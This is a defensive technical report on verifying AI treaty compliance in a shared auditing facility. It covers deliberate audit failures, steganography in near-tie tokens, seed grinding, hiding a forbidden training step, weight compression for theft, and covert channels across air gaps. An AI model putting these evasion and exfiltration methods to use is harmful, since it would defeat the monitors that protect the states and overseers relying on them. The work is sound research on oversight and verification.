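*Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes a leak of this kind in security devices such as smart cards. An attacker causes a temporary fault while the device is using a secret key. Even if the device checks its result and withholds a wrong one, the attacker still learns whether the fault made the result wrong, and that alone can reveal bits of the key.

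A dishonest cluster in the auditing room can cause the fault itself. Suppose the facility carries out 1,000 audits, numbered 0 to 999, and the verifier has programmed its cluster to leak the ten bits 1001101001, which represent 617 in binary. The cluster gives a wrong answer only in audit 617. The clusters disagree on that audit, so it produces no verdict, and the verifier's intelligence service learns the number by seeing which audit has no verdict.

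One failure among 1,000 audits can fall in 1,000 places, so it conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Three failures can fall in 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6, or about 166 million, combinations, so they convey about 27 bits. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum failure rate and investigate any cluster that exceeds it. The table shows how much such a cap would achieve if the facility carried out 1,000 audits a day.

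| Failures allowed per day | Most that a cluster could leak per day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 26 days |
| 3 | 27 bits | 10 days |
| 10 | 78 bits | 4 days |
| No limit | 1,000 bits | About 6 hours |

A cap slows the leak but does not stop it. Cankaya warns that even fewer than ten bits could matter, and ten bits could answer ten yes-or-no questions about a military model. The rate of leakage depends heavily on the period the cap covers. If the parties allowed three failures per year across 365,000 audits, the cluster could leak about 53 bits a year, and leaking a 256-bit key would take almost five years.

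Such a strict cap is useless if honest machines cannot meet it. If one audit in 1,000 failed by accident, the facility would use up its yearly allowance in about three days. Even a cap of three failures per day would cause a false alarm on about 2 percent of days, or about seven times a year.

The clusters could deal with many accidents by repeating a failed audit before anything left the room. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by accident, two failures in a row would happen once in a million audits, or about once every three years. The parties could then accept the yearly cap, and a cluster that failed on purpose would have to fail twice, which would look much more suspicious. The verdicts would have to come out in batches so that a delay did not reveal the repeat. Repeating an audit would not help with faults that occur every time, such as a difference in how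 two kinds of chip do arithmetic.

The facility could also release one report a day for all 1,000 audits. A missing report would then convey about one bit, but a single fault would hold back 999 good verdicts.

Provers can also leak information through hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 AI chips has about 96 hardware failures a day. A prover could convey about 13 bits to someone outside by faking a failure at a chosen point in an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. At the normal failure rate, this adds up to more than 1,000 bits a day. They suggest that the gateway could add its own fake failures that outsiders cannot tell from real ones.

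The auditing room could use the same method against the verifier's cluster. If it withheld ten verdicts at random, a deliberate failure would be one of 11 missing verdicts and would convey about 6.5 bits instead of 10. The prover must not choose which verdicts to withhold, or it could suppress the ones that showed cheating. A joint random choice, like the one in the gateway, would prevent this.

When a cluster exceeds the cap, the investigators will have trouble finding out why. The verifier cannot remove a machine that has processed the prover's secrets, even to show that it was just broken. The prover could examine the machine in the room but might then find the verifier's secret tests. Erasing the memory first would protect both sides but could destroy the evidence.

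## Can the facility reproduce the computations it has to check?

The caps on failed audits work only if honest computers almost always agree, and AI chips often do not. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same question 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) reran honest answers from four models and found at least one different token in 41 to 87 percent of them. A facility that demanded identical answers would therefore fail many honest provers.

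If the parties tolerate small differences, a cheating prover can use them to hide what it is doing. It could choose between equally plausible words to spell out a secret message. It could also run altered software that does forbidden work on the side, and blame the odd results on rounding. Honest clusters with different chips would also produce different results, so the parties could not keep a strict cap on failed audits.

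### Why the order of addition matters

Most AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

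An AI chip adds up thousands of products for each value it computes and divides the work among many small circuits. The order of the additions depends on the chip's design, the software, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A busy server may therefore give a slightly different result from a quiet one.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so a rerun with the same seed can use the same random numbers. But if two tokens almost tie, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer then builds on that different token.

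To keep one such difference from spoiling the whole comparison, the verifier can feed the recorded answer into the model and compute which token should have come next at each position. This takes only one pass through the model and, according to Karvonen and colleagues, often processes tokens three to five times faster than generating the answer did.

### Repeating a computation bit for bit

Most of these differences are not random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models from several companies on rented Nvidia chips, using two common programs without special settings. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as five things stayed fixed: the type of chip, the exact compressed weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size normally changes while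 a model is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list, including the drivers, the exact bytes of the prompt, the state of the caches and the random seed. It also warns that even a complete record does not guarantee an identical result. Cankaya found that one reason is software that lets circuits add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. Among the models he tested, this affected only some of those with weights compressed to whole numbers. A treaty could require provers to avoid such software.

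Chips of the same type gave identical results, as did closely related types such as the H100 and H200, but chips of different generations did not. The facility could buy the same chips as the prover, but then all three clusters might depend on one manufacturer.

Cankaya's alternative is an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and rounds at every step as an Nvidia chip would. To build it, he measured how the chips round certain functions, and for one function he recorded the result for every possible input in a 4-gigabyte table. He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its results for one of the model's main building blocks exactly matched those of four types of Nvidia chip, and it also matched a complete pass through the model on one type, the A100. But in one test on an H100, with an input of only 100 tokens, 38 percent of the values in one step differed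 because Nvidia's software had used an undocumented routine.

With an emulator, each party could use processors that it trusts and still get the same bits as the prover's chips. This would make it much easier to use clusters of different designs. But Cankaya has emulated only Nvidia chips and a model that uses all of its parts for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token. He expects the method to extend to these models because they use the same basic operations.

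Exact replay can also expose changes that an approximate comparison would miss. When Cankaya reran work from one chip generation on another without emulation, he could detect whether the prover had used a different method of compressing the weights. The effect of a different batch size, however, was no larger than the normal difference between the chips, so a prover could have added secret requests to the batch without being detected.

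An exact rerun of one request may reveal how many others ran beside it, but not what they were. Some batch sizes give identical results, and the content of the other requests never affected the one Cankaya was checking. The prover's records would have to account for the whole batch, and the verifier would have to be able to pick any request in it to rerun.

### Making different chips agree

The prover could also use software that always adds in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library that does this so that different Nvidia chips produce the same bits. RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications, the main work of an AI model, by less than 30 percent. With RepOps, running or training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 took around 60 percent longer.

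Whole numbers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model using only whole numbers gave identical results on two processor families, ARM and x86-64. However, converting a model to whole numbers changes it slightly, and a prover would have to run the converted version for its customers as well as for the inspectors.

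Some newer software gives the same result whatever the batch size. This makes honest reruns easier, but it also removes the trace an unreported request might leave. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose results depend on the properties the verifier wants to check. The parties would have to weigh that against the simpler record-keeping that batch-independent software allows.

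Reproducible results also help when two clusters disagree. In the Verde method, each side saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training, and sends their hashes to a referee. The referee finds the first checkpoint whose hashes differ. Both sides then rerun only the work between that checkpoint and the one before it, saving more checkpoints to find the first training step on which they disagree. They narrow that step down to a single operation in the same way, and the referee repeats that operation.

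The referee needs about one hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so a small trusted computer might be enough. With 20 checkpoints per round, the two sides repeat less than 6 percent of the training. The method identifies the wrong result if at least one side is honest, but it cannot distinguish cheating from a faulty chip.

### Hiding messages in rounding errors

If the verifier cannot replay a computation exactly, it has to judge whether rounding could explain a difference between its result and the recorded one. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the recorded token's score falls below the score of the token the verifier would have picked with the same seed. Rounding might have reversed the order of two scores as close as 11.98 and 12.00, but almost certainly not scores of 9 and 12.

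The tests covered three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using H200 and A100 chips and about a million tokens per setup. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. With only 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect weights compressed to 4 bits. It worked less well when the verifier had to accept results from several kinds of hardware. In that case, the basic version failed to detect a small change in how randomly the largest model's tokens were picked.

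This works well against a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, because the change affects every answer, but a spy can change far fewer tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much information a hacked server could hide in its answers. The server can send one bit at a position where the verifier would accept either of two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one.

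In their experiments, about 2 percent of token positions allowed more than one token. Two options at each of these positions would carry about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. Sending a 256-bit key would take 26 such answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models they tested, their method left less than 0.5 percent of the channel usable. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the thief has no side channel and cannot predict which answers the verifier will check.

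Their work did not settle when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising one at the first token the method rated as dangerous. This produced a false alarm in every series of honest answers and missed every attack by a server that did not have the seed. They then developed a method that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the same attacks after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, with no false alarms.

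An attacker with the seed can change tokens only where there is a near tie. The new method never detected such an attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers, even when the attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length in the test. A prover that runs its own servers would have the seed, so the parties should plan for this stronger attacker.

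With exact replay, a single changed token would be a violation. But a prover that chose its own seeds could try many until one produced an answer containing a hidden message, and every rerun would match. To prevent this, the two sides would have to choose the seeds together, as they would choose the random numbers in the Secure Gateway Device. A prover might also be able to vary the batch size to tip near ties between tokens the way it wanted. Nobody has measured how much information it could send this way.

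### How many computations must the facility check?

Rerunning everything would require a facility as large as the data centers it monitors. The verifier can instead check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,000 records at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters, as with random samples of chips, because each record picked has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false whether the prover has a million records or a trillion.

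As the number of records grows, the number of checks needed stays the same only if the prover falsifies the same fraction of them. Suppose it needs just 1,000 false records to hide a forbidden project. Among one million records, 3,000 checks would probably find one. Among one billion, they would have only a 0.3 percent chance. A small project is therefore easier to hide in a larger fleet. If only one record in a billion were false, the verifier would have to check 950 million records for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

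Regular checks help if the cheating continues. At 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would make about 1.1 million in a year. If one record in a million were false throughout that year, the chance of finding at least one false record would rise to about 67 percent. Repeated checks do not help against a violation that the prover needs to commit only once, such as using a model to plan one attack. The parties could check the most dangerous kinds of work more often, but the verifier would have to identify that work from descriptions the prover writes.

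The prover must commit to all its records before anyone knows which ones the verifier will pick. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, demonstrate the danger with a system that derives its choice from the prover's commitments. A cheater can make a false record, calculate whether the system would select it, and if so, change it slightly and try again. In their test on a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They recommend also basing the choice on an unpredictable random number that appears only after the prover has committed.

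### How large must the facility be?

Running a model takes roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token. Cankaya assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and a daily sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each. That comes to 2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per day. The table applies the same method to larger samples, assuming that a fast server processor works at 60 percent of its maximum speed and that emulating an AI chip takes ten times as much work. Cankaya considers this tenfold increase a minimum.

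| Requests checked per day | Tokens per request | Processors without emulation | Processors with emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 6,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 3,200 | 100,000 | 46 | 460 |
| 32,000 | 100,000 | 460 | 4,600 |

Cankaya gives a figure of 275 processors for the largest sample without emulation, but they would have to run at full speed all day. Even 4,600 processors would be few compared with the number of chips in a data center with 100,000 AI chips. If the facility used AI chips itself, a single chip that did 10¹⁵ calculations per second could in principle process the smallest sample in about an hour.

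Memory may matter more than speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Just holding it would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three clusters would need 39 chips, which should still fit in a small room. In his system overview, Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For ordinary use of models, the computers that do the reruns should not prevent this.

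### Why training is harder to check

A training run consists of many steps, in each of which the model processes a large batch of data and the software adjusts the weights. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ calculations over a million steps, and the facility has 100 chips that each do 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Rerunning one step would take about 17 minutes, and rerunning 3,000 randomly chosen steps would take five weeks. The same chips could rerun the smallest inference sample in less than a minute.

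The prover would also have to deliver the model as it was at the start of each chosen step. Arun and colleagues note that training software commonly stores additional data twice the size of the weights. At four bytes per number, a trillion-parameter model with this data would take up 12 terabytes, so 3,000 steps would require 36 petabytes. The prover could save fewer checkpoints, but it would have to repeat some of the training to recreate the rest.

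Training is also harder to reproduce exactly. The calculations that adjust the weights more often use software that adds numbers in a random order. Cankaya did not test training, but he notes that leading developers already prefer software with repeatable results because it makes training more stable. The facility would still have to reproduce the order in which thousands of chips combined their results, using far fewer chips.

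Finally, one false step in training can matter much more than one false answer in ordinary use. A cheating prover could train a forbidden model in secret and insert it into the records of a permitted run. Every step except the switch would pass a rerun, so a verifier that checked 3,000 of a million steps would have only a 0.3 percent chance of picking the false one.

The verifier could look for the switch by checking the steps in which the weights changed most. Arun and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this, called Proof-of-Learning, but say researchers have found many practical attacks on such methods. A prover could spread the change over thousands of false steps so that none stood out, although random checks would then be more likely to find one. Using both kinds of check seems better than using either alone, but nobody has shown that the combination would stop a state from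 cheating.

### Could mathematical proofs replace the reruns?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the parties could check that a model gave a recorded answer without a shared facility. The prover would keep its model and data on its own premises, commit to the weights, run the model, and produce a proof that those weights gave the answer. The verifier could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

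Until recently, the proofs took far too long. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. They cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

Generating proofs now takes much less computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a computation by the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Generating a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that speed, four such chips could prove a sample of 3,200 computations of this length every day. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is suitable only for models with public weights.

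FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it proved computations by Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. It handled about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens but by default checks only the last one. The system does not check random choices. The original version could produce only a limited number of proofs before it had to renew its commitment to the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that has no such limit and needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

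Lim and Yong reduced the work by proving only a sample of each computation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. The five always included the first and last parts, so a single false part elsewhere had only a 3 in 161 (1.9 percent) chance of being selected. Their system does not hide the weights either.

For sampled inference, a larger problem than speed is therefore that these systems prove a version of the model converted to whole numbers. In Solberg's test, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original in 86 percent of positions. If the prover served the original to its users, the proof would describe a computation that never took place, and its result would often differ from the answer the network tap recorded. To avoid this, the prover would have to switch all its users to the converted version. The proof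 would also have to show that the question and answer match the tap's hashes.

Training still takes far more computation to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (a short additional round of training) took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. At three minutes per step, proving a million steps would take one chip almost six years, and a leading model would take much longer.

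These proofs also do not protect the verifier's secrets. The prover has to run the computation it is proving, so it would see the questions in a secret test. Proofs could replace many routine reruns of approved models, which would reduce how much secret data enters the facility. But for secret tests and most checks on training, the prover's data would still have to go into a guarded room.

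## What does an air gap block, and what can still leak out?

An air gap blocks the two easiest ways to steal from the data center. Hackers in another country cannot reach a computer with no connection to an outside network, and a thief who controls a computer inside cannot copy files out at network speed. Without the air gap, a thief could copy out a terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits) in 80 seconds over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second.

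Attackers have crossed air gaps in other ways. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) cites a count of more than 17 kinds of malware built to attack isolated networks. One of them, Agent.btz, spread through classified American military networks on USB drives, and in 2008 the Defense Department banned such drives from government computers. Edward Snowden reportedly downloaded classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) onto portable storage devices. An air gap also doesn't protect against equipment altered before it arrived, or block the physical signals that all electronics give off.

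The attacks Guri describes require the attacker to infect the isolated computers first. In a neutral facility, the verifier could skip that step because one of the three clusters is its own.

A *side channel* is an unintended physical signal that reveals data, such as a chip's changing power draw. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists protecting AI chips against such leaks among the neglected areas governments should fund. A *covert channel* is a path someone deliberately uses to send data where the rules allow no communication. Covert channels are usually the greater danger, because the sender can choose a strong signal and repeat it until the receiver has every bit.

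### How much a faint signal can carry

Cankaya spent three weeks surveying these routes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The result, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), relies on a standard formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the most bits per second a route can carry. B is the width of the frequency range it uses, in hertz (cycles per second), and S/N is signal strength divided by noise strength. Defenders can reduce B with filters, reduce S with shielding, and raise N by broadcasting noise (jamming).

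A signal can be much weaker than the noise and still carry data. If the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is one thousandth over a frequency range of a billion hertz, the theoretical limit on the data rate is 10⁹ × log₂(1.001), or about 1.4 million bits per second. To bring the limit down to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. That ratio is about 62 decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten. Real transmitters fall short of the limit, but it is still the right figure to plan with because no attacker can exceed it.

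### Radio and magnetic fields

Ordinary computer parts can act as weak radio transmitters. *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists methods that reached up to 4,800 bits per second, over distances of about 5 to 10 meters. Three years later, according to MIRI, a team used radio waves from standard memory modules to send 300,000 bits per second at very close range and 100,000 through 15 centimeters of concrete. Because published speeds can rise this quickly, they are a poor guide to what a state could do, especially with a purpose-built transmitter.

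The standard defense is a closed metal box, or Faraday cage. At the frequencies the memory modules used, each 7 micrometers of steel weakens the signal by about 9 dB, so a sheet one millimeter thick would in theory weaken it by more than 1,200 dB. Real enclosures achieve around 100 dB because they need doors, air vents and openings for cables. MIRI suggests running air, water and cables through conduits with at least two right-angle bends.

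Jamming can mask much of the remaining leakage. The jammer produces noise that the attacker cannot predict, and it sits inside the enclosure so that the noise doesn't disturb radios elsewhere. A sensor beside it monitors for forbidden signals, either during brief pauses in the jamming or by subtracting the noise, whose exact pattern the defender knows. Engineers have shown that ordinary radio equipment can reduce its own noise by 39 dB through this kind of subtraction.

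Metal is much less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists 100 dB of protection against magnetic fields at 100,000 hertz but only 20 dB at 1,000 hertz, where one percent of the power gets through. Researchers have sent 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage to a sensor 1.5 meters away. The rate cannot rise much at such low frequencies, so MIRI leaves magnetic signals out of its defenses. But even 40 bits per second would leak a 256-bit key in 6.4 seconds. Distance is the most practical protection, because these fields weaken quickly as one moves away. The parties could keep people and equipment several meters from the walls.

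### Power cables and cooling pipes

A computer's power draw changes with its work, and the changes travel along the power cable. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), which compares published methods, gives a rate of 10 to 1,000 bits per second for leaking data this way with only malicious software on the computer and a sensor on the power line. A hidden device could send millions of bits per second over the same line, as household powerline internet adapters already do.

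Filters on the power cables block high frequencies and let through the 50 or 60 hertz that carries the power. Commercial filters usually also let through a few thousand hertz above that. If a filter leaves 10,000 hertz open and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry at most 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 67,000. MIRI considers a group of eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. Jamming could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, but 64 cables at 30 bits per second would still carry about 1,900, so a limit has to apply to the total across all routes.

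Cooling pipes create a similar problem. MIRI estimates that an electrical signal could carry hundreds of thousands of bits per second through the water, even if the water is quite pure. The proposed remedy is to connect the pipes and the water electrically to the enclosure, and to let the water fall through open air inside a transparent tank. The break in the water also stops sound from traveling along it, and inspectors could see any cable run through the pipe.

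### Sound

Software can make a computer's speakers produce tones too high for people to hear. Choi and colleagues list one such method at 10 to 166 bits per second. Without speakers, software can still vary the noise of the fans and hard drives, though *LED-it-GO* reports only about 900 bits per hour for the fans.

Purpose-built devices send data far faster. Researchers have used ultrasound to send 800,000 bits per second through 0.7 meters of air and 180,000 through 6 meters. Solid metal carries sound even better, and one team sent more than 17 million bits per second through 63.5 millimeters of steel. The metal experiments used clean, flat surfaces and contact gel, which an attacker would have trouble setting up secretly between two server racks.

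Sound passes poorly between air and metal, so a single metal panel weakens airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB. The parties could space the racks apart and stand each on vibration-absorbing mounts. Inspectors could also look for ultrasonic transmitters, which have no legitimate use in an AI server and must be exposed to the air to transmit well through it.

### Light and heat

Indicator lights can leak data by flickering too fast for people to notice. The experiment in *LED-it-GO* sent 4,000 bits per second from a hard drive's light, and Guri reports that cameras can read such lights from tens or even hundreds of meters away. The camera needs a clear view, so a room without windows mostly solves this. The parties would still need to be careful with any cameras they install inside, because an attacker might use them as receivers.

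A hidden optical fiber is much harder to deal with. It is less than a millimeter thick, so a builder could put one inside almost any solid object. It can carry data as light and pick up vibrations along its length, so a wall containing one could act as a microphone. MIRI expects optimized equipment could receive millions of bits per second this way. The best protection is the joint supervision of construction discussed earlier. The repeater in Cankaya's design already removes signals hidden in the light on fibers that are supposed to leave the room.

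Heat is the slowest route. Choi and colleagues give a rate of 1 to 8 bits per hour between neighboring computers, and *LED-it-GO* gives the distance as 40 centimeters. At that rate, an undisturbed attacker could still send a 256-bit key in 32 hours to 11 days. Keeping receivers a few meters away would probably prevent this, although warm water leaving the building might carry a very slow signal farther.

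### Government standards for shielded rooms

Builders often confuse two United States standards. The first, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), covers the rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, such a room may not need radio shielding. Where it does, the standard shows metal foil between two layers of drywall, and the screws that hold the second layer pierce the foil. The standard relies partly on the distance between the room and the edge of the site.

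The second is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. It calls for a sealed metal enclosure that weakens radio signals by as much as 100 dB, to one ten-billionth of their power. Every power line needs a filter that provides 100 dB from 1,000 hertz upward. The enclosure must maintain its performance for at least five years. Testers place a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, and measure around the door frame, air ducts, filters and joints. The lowest result is the whole room's rating. This standard is closer to what a neutral facility needs, because an attacker will look for the weakest joint.

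*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for how an AI company could reach Security Level 5, combines the two. The company's most sensitive network would have no outside connection and would run in rooms built to the intelligence standard, with radio shielding and filtered power. The racks that hold the most valuable weights would also have enclosures that meet NSA 94-106. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these rooms, which in a neutral facility would conflict with the rivals' wish to watch the equipment.

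The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area holding the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to prevent model theft even if nobody notices the attempt. It works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to come out. A facility that releases short verdicts would easily meet this condition. It would still need the shielding, because the limit controls only the official cable.

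MIRI proposes a cheaper mix of sheet metal, filters, jammers and sensors for the prover's large server halls, where full NSA enclosures would be difficult to combine with so much air, power and cabling. This would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, which cost $4 million each. The estimate covers only parts, and guards would cost more. Each inspection that took apart ten racks could also put tens of millions of dollars of hardware out of use. Nobody has yet built a prototype, and the survey recommends that states build one and try to defeat it before trusting the design.

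### How much leakage matters

Cankaya mainly concludes that holding leakage below a few thousand bits per second is far easier than eliminating it. Defenders can then ignore the slowest routes and use ordinary materials against the faster ones. Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits per second, the rate assumed in the earlier comparison, a terabyte of weights would take 250 years to leak and a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second.

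Thieves can shorten the first figure by compressing the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression has to leave the model fast enough to use, whereas a thief can spend a lot of time restoring it afterward. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on about 0.01 percent as much data as its original training used, the model lost 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Larger models may compress even better, and Brown and colleagues think 0.1 bits per parameter might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals.

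A trillion-parameter model normally fills a terabyte. Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, it would take 36 years to leak at 1,000 bits per second. The table uses the more pessimistic figure of 0.1 bits per parameter.

| Leakage rate | Terabyte of weights | Same model at 0.1 bits per parameter | One megabyte of code | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 3,200 years | 93 days | 4 minutes |
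| 1,000 bits per second | 250 years | 3 years | 2 hours | 0.26 seconds |
| 100,000 bits per second | 2.5 years | 12 days | 80 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

At 1,000 bits per second, even a heavily compressed model would probably be out of date before a thief finished copying it. The model's training code could leak within hours. Encryption keys are the most exposed, especially if couriers carry encrypted copies of the prover's files to a facility in another country.

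### Why the checking room needs a stricter limit

In the prover's server halls, the verifier tries to stop the prover from getting the results of secret work past the network taps. A few thousand bits per second would be too little to coordinate a training run across separate groups of chips, which normally exchange enormous amounts of data. MIRI's limit seems reasonable for this purpose.

A rate of 1,000 bits per second is less reassuring for text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token takes about 18 bits, so that rate could carry about 57 tokens per second, or almost five million per day. A prover that used an approved model for forbidden work could therefore send out many written answers. Cankaya regards this kind of violation as the hardest to detect. The prover would still have to hide a transmitter and risk its discovery.

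In the checking room, the verifier's own computers process the prover's data, so the prover has to worry about leaks to the verifier. Those computers could search the files for the most valuable facts and send only those, which would require neither the weights nor a fast connection. Cankaya writes that there is "practically no tolerance" for leakage to the verifier, though he accepts some leakage in the server halls.

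The verifier's secrets could also leak. The prover's cluster receives the same programs and tests as the others, so it could send the verifier's secret questions to a receiver outside the wall. If the room is on the prover's premises, the prover could choose where to put that receiver.

### Can a small room be shielded well enough?

The checking room is small, at perhaps three racks, so it can have much heavier shielding than a server hall could. Even with perfect shielding, a dishonest cluster could leak about 53 bits per year by deliberately failing audits, under the strictest cap considered earlier. That rate is a sensible target for physical leakage, since paying to push leakage much lower would achieve little.

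A route that carries 1,000 bits per second could leak about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in a year. Reducing this to about 50 bits would require a signal some 600 million times weaker, or 88 dB. Builders could achieve this for radio by putting a room that already met the looser limit inside a complete NSA 94-106 enclosure, which might add another 100 dB at high frequencies. Manufacturers already sell such enclosures for embassies and secure computer rooms. Three racks would need few cables and pipes through the wall, so the builders could test every opening.

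The slower routes are harder to block. The same enclosure might provide only 20 dB against low-frequency magnetic fields, and no filter can block the frequency that carries the power. Because the room is small, the parties could leave an empty, guarded space around it so that nobody could put a magnetic sensor near the wall. They could also run the computers at a constant load, or on batteries for a few hours with the outside power cable unplugged. Recharging the batteries would still reveal roughly how much energy the work had used, which might convey a few bits. The power supply, which Cankaya leaves open, seems to be the most important gap in the physical design.

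A strong hidden transmitter could also overcome part of the shielding. If it transmitted one watt, a 100 dB wall would still let through a ten-billionth of a watt, which a sensitive receiver just outside might detect. A sensor in the room would notice such a strong signal at once, so the attacker would have to use a much weaker one. But an alarm alone would not protect a key that leaks in a quarter of a second, so the sensor would have to cut the power automatically and quickly. At 1,000 bits per second, a delay of one hundredth of a second would let ten bits out.

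Jamming is more complicated in the checking room because the prover and verifier own it jointly. In the server halls, the verifier runs the jammer and keeps the noise pattern secret from the prover. If the verifier also ran the only jammer in the checking room, it could subtract its own noise from a recording and read whatever its cluster had sent. The prover would therefore need a second jammer with a pattern the verifier could not predict, while the verifier would still need its own to protect its tests. Each side would then have a device in the room that transmits random-looking signals, and the other side could not easily tell whether they contained a message. Shielding avoids this problem because it has no secret pattern, and both sides can inspect and test the same metal wall. For a room this small, it makes sense to spend most of the money on the enclosure and use jamming only where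 the shielding is weak.

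## What has to cross the air gap, and how can it cross safely?

Shielding blocks signals that should not leave the room, but the facility still has to take some things in and let others out to verify anything. Each exchange gives at least one of the two states a way to attack.

| What crosses | Direction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments from the prover's data center | In | Someone substitutes a list that matches false records |
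| Challenges (the verifier's choice of records to check) | In | The choice hides instructions for the verifier's own cluster |
| The prover's records, models and settings | In | A file exploits a bug or misleads an AI inspector |
| Test programs and secret questions | In | A program steals secrets, or the prover learns the questions |
| Software updates and spare parts | In | Someone has altered them |
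| Verdicts | Out | The answers reveal more than the parties agreed |
| Alarms | Out | Their timing carries data |
| Failed parts | Out | Their memory still holds secrets |

Some of these are fairly easy to handle. Both parties already hold identical copies of the commitments, so each can supply its own list and the clusters can compare them. When hardware fails, the parties could agree that nothing that can store data ever leaves. A broken server would go into a locked store or a shredder inside the room, unless the parties could confirm that its memory was empty.

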